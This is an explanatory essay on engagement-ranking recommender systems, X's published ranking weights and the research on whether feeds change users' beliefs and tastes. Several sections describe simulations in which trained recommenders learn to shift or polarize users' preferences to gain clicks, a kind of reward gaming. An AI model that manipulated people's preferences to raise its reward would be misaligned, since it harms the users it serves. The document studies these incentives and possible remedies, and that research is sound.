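# What engagement-optimizing recommender systems show about machine influence on individuals

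## How recommender systems learn from behaviour, and why their record matters

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, products) for each user, using predictions learned from behaviour. Consumer platforms began adopting them on a large scale in the mid-2000s. Amazon uses one to suggest products, YouTube to fill its home page, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) to build their main feeds, so these systems now determine much of what billions of people see. Most social platforms design them to increase engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement-based ranking orders items by how much engagement each is predicted to get from the user. In experiments, researchers often compare it with the older chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

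### How a feed comes together

A large platform holds hundreds of millions of items, too many to score every time somebody opens the app. The software therefore first retrieves a small set of candidates from the whole catalogue, then ranks only those (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026, *Agentic AI*).

X is the easiest case to describe in detail, because the company has released parts of its code since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, and the software finds them through models of the user's interests and past interactions. A machine-learning model then estimates how the user would respond to each post, and the software turns these estimates into a score and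 sorts the posts by it. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements. In the August 2026 code, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the software starts with a few thousand posts and shows the user 35.

The platform then records what the user does with those 35 posts. The user's recent history shapes the next search for candidates, and engineers use the accumulated records to retrain the model. The records hold people's responses to posts the system picked, so they provide little evidence of how the same people would have responded to the posts it left out.

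The score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the company's judgment of what each action is worth.

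Suppose there are only two actions, a like with a weight of 1 and a reply with a weight of 10. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from this user and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

- Post A scores (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20.
- Post B scores (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.54.

Post B ranks first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like post A. If a reply counted the same as a like, post A would lead by 0.11 to 0.09. Post B moves ahead once a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. Changing that one number in a configuration file is enough to reverse the order, even if the user and the posts stay the same.

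### The weights X has published

The ten-to-one ratio in the example happens to match the basic weights that X published in August 2026. Li and Gao report that in the 2023 release a reply counted for 13.5, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5, so a reply carried 27 times the weight of a like. The code X released in 2025 had much less information about the weights. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the working code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that decide ranking and filtering were among the hardest to inspect. When X published code again in January 2026, researchers told Engadget that it still lacked what an outsider would need (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*).

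The release of 13 August 2026 disclosed much more, including the working weights. Social Media Today listed rounded values for the main ones, and the Russian-language news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gave the exact figures.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
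| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. Many readers divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Antipov relays X's explanation that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.023.

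Part of each weight only corrects for how rare the action is, so the weights are an imperfect measure of how much X values each action. Some of the later adjustments are easier to read as policy. JOPR describes several. The software multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, lowers the scores of the second and later posts by the same author, and occasionally moves a post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth place. When two people follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

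The weights also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after the 2023 release that platforms adjust their weights often, and that X had already updated its file once. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's reading of the newest code, Mick reports that by about the start of December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. An experiment on X's feed therefore tests the feed of a particular month. Bekavac and Mayer also caution that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

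### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

X's weights are one way to define engagement, and YouTube has changed its own definition. Its early recommendations relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Around 2011 and 2012, the company switched to watch time and session length as its main targets, according to Gamba and colleagues.

Suppose that 10% of people shown video C click on its lurid thumbnail, but they leave after 30 seconds on average. Only 4% click on video D, but they stay for five minutes. A system that ranks by clicks puts C first. If it switches to ranking by expected watch time, it puts D first, because D averages 12 seconds per showing (0.04 × 300) and C averages 3 (0.10 × 30).

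Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the change, and both appear in YouTube's public statements and in the literature. The first is that targeting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while watching to the end is better evidence that a video delivered what it promised. The second is that longer sessions leave room for more advertisements, and YouTube was then trying to make its advertising business work at scale. Both can be true, but they differ over whose interests the new target mainly served. That depends on whether people are glad afterwards of the time they spent, which researchers have not settled. Time spent watching measures behaviour, which can differ from stated preference, meaning what users say they want when asked.

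### Five things a feed might change

People who say that algorithms influence us may mean any of several effects, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most direct effect is on exposure, meaning what a person sees. A ranking system changes exposure by definition, but the direction and size of the change are open questions. The next most direct effect is on time and behaviour, meaning how long people stay, how often they return, and what they click, share or buy. Platforms measure these constantly because they are what their recommender systems optimize for.

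Beliefs and attitudes are further removed from what a feed directly controls. They include what a person thinks is true, which policies they support, and how they feel about political opponents. A feed could double the amount of partisan material someone sees without changing any of these.

A preference shift, a change in what a person wants or likes, is the hardest of the five to identify. Someone who watches more cooking videos this year may have grown fonder of cooking or may just have had more cooking videos to choose from, and the viewing log looks the same either way.

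The fifth is the supply of content. People who post for an audience notice which posts get seen and make more like them. This can affect users even when nobody has altered how their own feeds are ranked, because the posts themselves have changed.

The research literature does not distinguish very well between exposure and attitudes. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorted 144 articles by outcome and found fragmented terminology, including at least twelve definitions of polarization. Its own standardized definition of radicalization covers "items or individual attributes going towards an extreme". Under that definition, studies of radicalization could include both a study of which videos YouTube recommends, which measures exposure, and a study of what its viewers come to believe, which measures attitudes.

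### How researchers measure influence

The most direct way to test whether a feed changes people is to change some people's feeds and leave others' alone. A randomized experiment assigns feeds by chance, so the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. Observational studies, which only watch what people do, have more trouble identifying the cause. Someone who sees a lot of extreme content may hold extreme views because of it, or may have sought it out because they already held those views.

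Random assignment has its own weakness on a social network. Pappalardo and colleagues note that people in the comparison group are always indirectly affected by the recommendations, since they read and answer people in the other group. This makes random assignment nearly useless for measuring how ranking changes what people post. If ranking makes everybody's posts angrier, both groups read angrier posts, and the difference between them can be zero. Outsiders also lack access to much of the evidence, because platforms run controlled tests on their users all the time but share few of the results.

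Many surveys measure political feeling with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party, so someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60 points.

Different studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of the ordinary spread between people:

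effect in SD = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

If feeling thermometer ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points, a feed that raises people's ratings by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. That is small enough that most people would not notice it in a friend, though it might still matter across a whole electorate.

Small effects take large studies to find. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, and about 39,000 in each to detect 0.02 SD. The meaning of a null result, where a study detects no effect, therefore depends on the margin of error. Suppose two experiments both estimate that a feed has zero effect, one with a margin of error of ±0.03 SD and the other ±0.4 SD. The first rules out all but a tiny average effect, while the second was too small to rule out a substantial one.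 Even the first result applies only to the feed, people and weeks studied.

### The precedent for persuasive AI

Interest in this record has grown with a forecast about AI. In late October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on X that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (the post is reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He was still worried about AI persuasion in October 2025, when he took part in a public conversation for Conversations with Tyler. The notes to *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) list among its topics why accidental persuasion by AI troubles him more than an intentional takeover.

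Altman's post gave no argument and did not mention social media. The usual argument is roughly that a machine that observes a person closely enough can predict how that person will respond to different messages, and so can pick the message that works. Proponents add that feeds have done this to billions of people for years and have already changed what those people think and want, so a more capable machine with more intimate data should be able to do far more. In a well-known version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system that maximizes clicks gains by making its users more predictable.

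The first step of the argument is sound to the extent that X's model does predict dozens of possible responses by an individual user to each post. Whether feeds have already changed people is an empirical question, which researchers have tested on real users, sometimes in very large numbers. Recommender systems offer the longest record of machines optimizing against data about individuals, so it makes sense to examine that record before trusting a forecast.

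But companies built these systems to hold attention, not to change minds. Every action in X's published table is something a user does on the platform. A predicted reply adds the same amount to the score whether the user would come away persuaded or furious, and no term rewards a change of opinion. If feeds have moved attitudes a lot, they did so as a side effect, which would make the forecast more worrying. If they have moved attitudes very little, that counts against the idea that detailed behavioural data automatically gives a machine power over beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about a machine trained to persuade, or about a chatbot, which writes its own replies, whereas a feed can only choose among things other people have made.

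## Why a system that maximizes engagement could gain by changing its users

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can show a person items that suit their present tastes, but can also get more clicks by changing those tastes until they are easier to satisfy. He adds that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so such an algorithm would tend to push people towards the extremes, even if nobody at the company intended it. He writes as though this has already happened, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the results.

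One objection is that the logic is sound but probably doesn't describe present systems. Changing what people want is hard, and any gain from doing so would be small compared with the random variation in what people click on and the much easier gain from serving the tastes they already have. Some apparent changes of taste also just reflect new information, as when YouTube introduces someone to a channel they would have liked all along.

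### When changing the user pays

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item in each of 30 sessions. The user clicks on item A 50% of the time. They click on item B 40% of the time at first, but after ten showings they come to like it and the rate rises to 70%.

- Always showing A yields 30 × 0.5 = 15 clicks.
- Always showing B yields (10 × 0.4) + (20 × 0.7) = 18 clicks.

In this example, the recommender gets more clicks by changing the user's tastes. If the rate for B rises only to 45%, B yields 13 clicks and the recommender gets more by leaving them alone. At 55%, both items yield 15 clicks. The recommender therefore has an incentive to change the user only if the user's tastes are malleable enough.

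The gain also depends on how long the user stays. Even with the rise to 70%, B only catches up with A at the fifteenth session. If the ten showings drive away more than about a fifth of users, the gain disappears. The loss of users could be large. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a simulated recommender that was built to polarize its users and lost close to half of the centrists.

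The example also shows that noise is a weaker objection than it seems, at least where a platform tries both strategies for long enough. A single user's clicks on A over 30 sessions have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a gain of three clicks is hard to see in one person. With a thousand users on each item, the average difference would be obvious, and large platforms have far more users than that. The harder problem is that the system has to accept fewer clicks for ten sessions before it has any evidence that B will bring more clicks overall.

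### Myopic and long-horizon training

Whether a system would ever accept that early loss depends on what its training rewards. Engineers often write the total reward as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, such as a click, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A myopic system has γ = 0, so only the immediate response matters. A long-horizon system has γ close to 1 and aims for the most engagement over many interactions. Engineers usually train long-horizon systems by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow.

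In the 30-session example, a myopic system keeps showing A because 50% is higher than 40%. Always showing B gives a higher discounted total only if the discount factor γ is above roughly 0.9. X's published score is myopic in form because it adds up the predicted responses to a single post.

This suggests training recommenders myopically as an easy safeguard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how reliable that safeguard is. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For a recommender, the inputs are its users. A recommender can change which people use the service, for instance by driving moderates away, or change what the people who stay are interested in. Either change can make clicks easier to predict.

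Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method gives the system no way to learn to act on it. They built two very simple tests to see which training methods keep such an incentive hidden.

One example is a prediction task with two random targets, both averaging zero. Guessing zero for both gives the best immediate score. But if the system guesses more than 0.5 for one target, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. A system that does this scores worse now in exchange for an easier task later.

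The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the system plays against its previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point, so always defecting averages −0.5 points per round, while always cooperating averages 0. A myopic system, which considers only the current round, should defect every time, so cooperation is evidence that the incentive to influence later rounds is no longer hidden.

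Ordinary myopic training passed both tests, but many systems failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. It trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures were especially common with large populations and frequent replacement, and they occurred even when the replacement step used only the latest round's score. A copy that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it benefits from that earlier move and tends to outscore the defectors. Q-learning, a standard method, also failed in three of five runs with γ set to zero and no population, cooperating 80–90% of the time in those runs.

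The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the copies through separate environments so that none benefits from its own earlier moves. This reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most conditions, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing a type of article raised a user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more change only when accuracy was above about 60%, apparently because weaker systems could not gain by changing users. The remedy, context swapping, did not work well in this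 simulation, the test that most resembled a real feed.

Something similar could happen at a company that never uses population-based training. If engineers try several myopic rankers for months and keep the one with the best user retention, they are selecting for long-term effects, regardless of what each ranker was trained to do. This selection would be much weaker than in the simulation, because a company compares only a few versions, while population-based training compares many, repeatedly.

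### User tampering

Training a recommender over a long horizon makes the incentive to change its users explicit. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formally define this concern in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward directly, when the user clicks on it, or indirectly, by changing the user's interests, which then affect later clicks and rewards.

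The diagram treats interests as separate from clicks because the same clicks can have different causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

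User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's interests. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on anyone's preferences. Only a simulation can fully test for exploitation, because nobody can train a real recommender on people whose preferences it cannot affect.

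In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article of either other kind. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed partisan users to react against the other side, so each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user tends to raise that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75%. They based this loosely on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

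The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. For left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whose tastes the simulation did not allow it to change, what they already liked.

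A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then used only the one with the most clicks per showing. This supports the objection that changing users adds little to serving their existing tastes. The comparison is imperfect because some of the random articles came from the opposing side and so polarized users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a more worrying lesson from the similar scores, which is that an algorithm can settle on tampering even when the advantage is small or doesn't matter to the company. Theirs did so in every retraining, though a policy without deliberate tampering would have done about as well.

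One possible remedy is to reward a recommender for the engagement predicted from the user's original tastes, so that changing those tastes would not increase its reward. But people also change their tastes for their own reasons. If someone becomes interested in politics after an election, a recommender rewarded for matching their old tastes would serve them badly.

### Measuring a preference shift in a simulation

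Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to tell unwanted changes from ordinary ones. Russell is one of the co-authors. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ, a list of numbers, and an item as another vector xₜ of the same length. Engagement is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

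engagement = uₜ · xₜ

If a user's preferences for cooking and politics are (0.8, 0.2), a pure cooking video, (1, 0), gets an engagement of 0.8 and a pure politics video, (0, 1), gets 0.2. If a recommender then shifts the user's preferences to (0.3, 0.9), the politics video gets 0.9, and an ordinary engagement measure records the improvement but not the change in preferences.

Real platforms can observe which items they showed and which ones people chose, but not people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. They use an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices to predict the user's next choice from that estimate, and they train the network by comparing the prediction with the actual choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they estimate the user's preferences, simulate a choice from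 the items the new recommender would show, add that choice to the history, and repeat. A company can use this method to estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before anybody uses it.

They then compare the forecast with a "safe shift", a path of preferences that they consider unlikely to be harmful. One version keeps the user's initial preferences fixed. Another uses the preferences the user would develop with a random recommender, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

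D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ(policy) − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

Here xₜ is the item the user chose under the recommender's policy, Σ sums over the time steps and E averages over possible outcomes. In the example, the politics video is worth 0.9 under the shifted preferences and 0.2 under the original ones, so it adds 0.7 to the distance D. D is large when people engage with things they would not have cared for on the safe path.

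Carroll and colleagues tested three main policies on simulated users. They scored each policy on actual engagement and on how engaging its chosen items would have been under each of the two safe preferences. They trained the penalized policy to maximize all three scores together.

| Policy | Actual engagement | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
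| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Rounding explains the small differences between the totals and the sums of the columns.)

The unpenalized long-horizon policy's total was 35% worse than the myopic policy's, which was 40% worse than the penalized policy's. These percentages depend on how the total is defined, since two of its three parts reward staying close to a safe shift. The unpenalized long-horizon policy got the most engagement, 31% more than the myopic policy. Its users' preferences ended up concentrated in one region, far from where they had started. The negative numbers mean that these users were choosing things they would have disliked if they had the safe preferences.

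The penalty cut engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalized long-horizon policy. Carroll and colleagues call the engagement "slightly lower", but a company that sells advertising would probably consider the loss large. When they trained both policies using the learned model of users instead of the simulation's true rules, the penalized policy did far better, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36. That matters because a real company would never have the true rules.

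Carroll and colleagues built the incentive to change users into their simulation. The simulated users chose more consistently in some regions of preference space than in others, so a recommender could gain by moving them to those regions. The researchers acknowledge that not all real settings work this way. It is also debatable which preference shifts should count as safe. Someone might discover a lasting love of opera through a recommender, and the method would count this as a problem if a random feed would never have led them to it.

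### How a myopic system can change users without gaining from it

The myopic policy in that simulation moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon policy, but less far. Even without being rewarded for changing people, a system can do so through a feedback loop. The system shows a person what they seem to like, the exposure strengthens that preference, and the person's stronger response leads the system to show more of the same.

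In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied this loop by simulating a user and a recommender that showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking on an item moved the user's interest in it slightly in one direction, and not clicking moved it equally far in the other. For some items, a click increased interest, so early clicks made later ones more likely.

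One study compared five recommenders. Interests changed fastest under the one that always showed the items in which the user's interest could change most quickly, and this recommender also maximized long-run engagement. The second fastest knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five strongest. It did not plan ahead, but it still drove interests towards extremes. Two algorithms that sometimes tried less familiar items were slower. Random recommendations also made interests drift, but much more slowly. Under every recommender except the random one, the five items shown most often soon matched the user's five strongest interests.

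Better prediction can therefore speed up the loop, even when the system gains nothing from the change. Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were continual exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items, which together can keep any one item from being shown indefinitely. The greedy recommender drifted even with a growing supply, because it kept returning to the items it ranked highest.

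The mathematical results on unlimited drift assume that strong interests tend to keep growing and strong dislikes tend to deepen. This assumption doesn't fit people who get bored. If the hundredth cooking video appeals to them less than the tenth, repetition limits the interest it first created. Researchers would have to measure real tastes to find out whether they behave more like those in the simulation or fade with repetition.

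### Long-horizon training on real platforms

At least one large platform has used long-horizon training on its users. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning system that decided whether Facebook sent certain push notifications. The previous system predicted the chances of a click and other responses, then combined them in a weighted sum much like the feed scores described earlier. The new one estimated the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. Its reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Engineers retrained it daily on data from the people who received its notifications.

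Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions". A related system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly activity without lowering notification quality.

Before training, engineers could run a tool that checked whether any recorded feature of the situation both depended on the system's actions and helped to predict reward. If none did, a simpler method than reinforcement learning was enough. This pattern is close to the causal route in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, but Facebook's engineers treated it as a sign that reinforcement learning suited the problem. The feature could be as ordinary as how recently the person had opened the app, so passing the check does not mean that the system was changing anyone's tastes. A system that can only send or drop a notification also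 has far fewer ways to change tastes than one that chooses videos.

YouTube's case is closer to Russell's worry. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that YouTube used reinforcement learning as one of many sources of candidate videos for its recommendations, and that the method increased viewing time by 0.85% in live tests. Minmin Chen, a Google researcher who worked on the system, said that it could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. In 2019, the New Statesman presented her remark as a sinister boast and described the system as designed to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. The "different state" might be a new taste, or just knowledge of a channel the person would always have enjoyed, and either could explain the gain in viewing time.

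A technical problem also gives reason to doubt that such systems plan very far ahead. A platform usually trains a new recommender on records collected by an old one, so it has to give extra weight to sequences that the new recommender would have been more likely to produce. If the new one is twice as likely as the old to make each of ten recommendations, the full correction gives that sequence a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few unusual sequences can then dominate the training. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) limits how many steps enter the correction for this reason. Its method aims to increase reward over a whole session rather than a single click, but it gives a recommendation no credit for changing a user's taste in a way that increases engagement a month later.

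### From simulations to real users

The demonstrations by Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll and their colleagues are simulations, and the researchers programmed any simulated users to be changeable. The simulations establish that ordinary training methods can find and use an incentive to change people if one exists, but they can't establish how strong that incentive is on YouTube or Facebook. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

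*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere, while studies of real users are limited by platform restrictions and short observation periods. Short periods are a particular problem here because a strategy of changing people would reduce engagement at first and increase it later.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment that found a feedback loop on a real platform. The platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good, which changed users' behaviour. The recommender learned from the new behaviour and gave more of the feed to some categories of content, which kept engagement higher after the campaign ended. But the campaign started the change, so the experiment is not evidence that the recommender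 had learned to change people to increase engagement. The higher engagement also does not show that anyone's tastes had shifted.

A more direct test would randomly assign users to myopic and long-horizon versions of the same recommender for several months, then offer everyone the same choices outside the feed. If the long-horizon group had come to prefer what its recommender gained from showing, that would be good evidence for Russell's claim. The claim also depends on recommendations being able to change what people like, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.

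## Whether recommendations have been shown to change what people like

The earliest experiments on this question were about ratings. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed people a recommender's rating while they rated films they had already seen, and their ratings moved towards the one shown. Recommenders learn from ratings, so one worry was that if they also influence them, each rating contains less information about the person and is less useful for recommending films to anybody else. The recommender would also look more accurate than it is, because its users have moved towards its predictions.

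Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in three controlled laboratory experiments, reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* In the first two, participants saw a recommender's rating for a television programme and gave their own immediately after watching it. The displayed rating acted as an anchor, pulling participants' ratings towards it. The third experiment showed that this effect was linear within individual participants, whose ratings moved in proportion to how far the researchers shifted the displayed rating. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed.

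A recommender can therefore change what people say they like, but it is less clear that it changed what they actually liked. Someone torn between three and four stars may choose four because the screen shows four, without enjoying the programme any more. The role of reliability suggests that participants treated the displayed rating as evidence about the programme. They answered straight after watching, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted until the next day or influenced what they chose to watch next.

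### Attention and information

The most detailed evidence on how a recommendation changes a choice comes from MovieLens, a free, noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings for each user and split them, in order of predicted rating, into sets of three. They randomly assigned one film from each set to a recommendation group, one to a survey-only group and one to a control group. Only films in the recommendation group could appear among the user's "top picks".

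Users who came to the site took a survey about ten films from the first two groups. For each film they hadn't watched, they estimated how they would rate it and said how sure they were. The survey showed each film's title and poster but not the site's predicted rating. Films that appeared only in the survey therefore got some of users' attention without the site's endorsement.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. These are the shares of films they watched, counting only the threes in which at least one film appeared in the survey or the recommendations:

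| Group | Stricter measure of watching | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommended | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The looser measure counts any new rating. The survey gave people a reason to rate films they had seen long before, which probably explains why the survey-only films score so much higher on it. The stricter measure requires some evidence that the person watched the film during the study. By that measure, recommending a film more than doubled viewing compared with the survey alone.

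Aridor and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to information, since users learn from a recommendation that the site predicts they will like the film. The latest version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), again finds that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced users. Attention could still explain some of the difference, because a top pick can stay on the home page for several visits, one click away from its trailer, while a survey film appears briefly with nothing to click on. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, but the survey had no such effect.

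The direct evidence that recommendations change beliefs is weaker than the viewing figures would suggest. On average, recommending a film brought the user's expected rating only 0.015 stars closer to the site's prediction, on a five-star scale, with a margin of error of about ±0.024. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero and rules out an average effect of more than about 0.04 stars. The estimated effect was larger when users were less sure of their expected rating, but it was still only about 0.055 stars for the films they were least sure about. The effect may be so small partly because users who were persuaded by a recommendation watched the film, and so were not counted in the later survey of unwatched films.

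This differs greatly from the anchoring results. Aridor and colleagues see no conflict, because Cosley and colleagues asked about films people had seen. Another difference is that the MovieLens survey hid the site's prediction, and an anchor may have much less effect once people can't see it.

None of this measures a change in taste. In the researchers' framework, each film has a fixed quality for each user, and a recommendation can only change the user's estimate of it. They tested whether recommending a film made users more certain about similar films and detected no effect, but greater certainty about thrillers would not mean that users liked them more. A change in taste would also be hard to detect with this design. If recommendations made someone like thrillers more, that person would probably watch more of the thrillers in the control group too, so comparing the groups would not reveal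 the change.

### What the algorithm learns about the user

Netflix ran a far larger experiment, covering 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement that engineers released during that time. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the improved system recommended fewer of the biggest hits and more titles of moderate popularity, and that subscribers' viewing shifted the same way.

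They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all titles:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 0.5 if two titles each get half of all plays, and 0.1 if ten titles each get a tenth. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers also watched 0.37% more, or about 13 extra seconds for every hour, and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

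Aridor and colleagues suggest that when a subscriber moves from a hit to a lesser-known drama, the recommender has got better at finding dramas the person would have liked anyway. This is a simpler explanation than a change in taste. Popular titles generate the most data, so a recommender that can't predict someone's tastes well tends to suggest hits, and a better one does so less often. In support of this, subscribers found 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. The proportion of plays that got a thumbs-up fell slightly, perhaps because people were also playing things they liked less.

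This explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't have revealed a change of taste. The model behind it holds tastes fixed, and every recorded choice took place on Netflix, with the new recommender still arranging the home page. Both groups also had personalized recommendations throughout, so the results measure two months of improvements, a much smaller difference than having a recommender or not.

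The experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* followed users after the intervention ended. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers to go to sleep. For each of a random 10% of users, the platform raised these clips' recommendation scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in that user's feed.

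The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Only about 18% of treated users received a clip, compared with 2% of the comparison group. If the whole effect came from the additional 16% who received one, their late-night use nearly doubled, a surprisingly large response to one short video.

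The researchers argue that the lasting change was mostly in the algorithm. The system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it lacked the data to predict that they would like them until the campaign supplied it. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, and books' share was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. There was no change in viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. This is evidence against the idea that users had simply grown fonder of the app.

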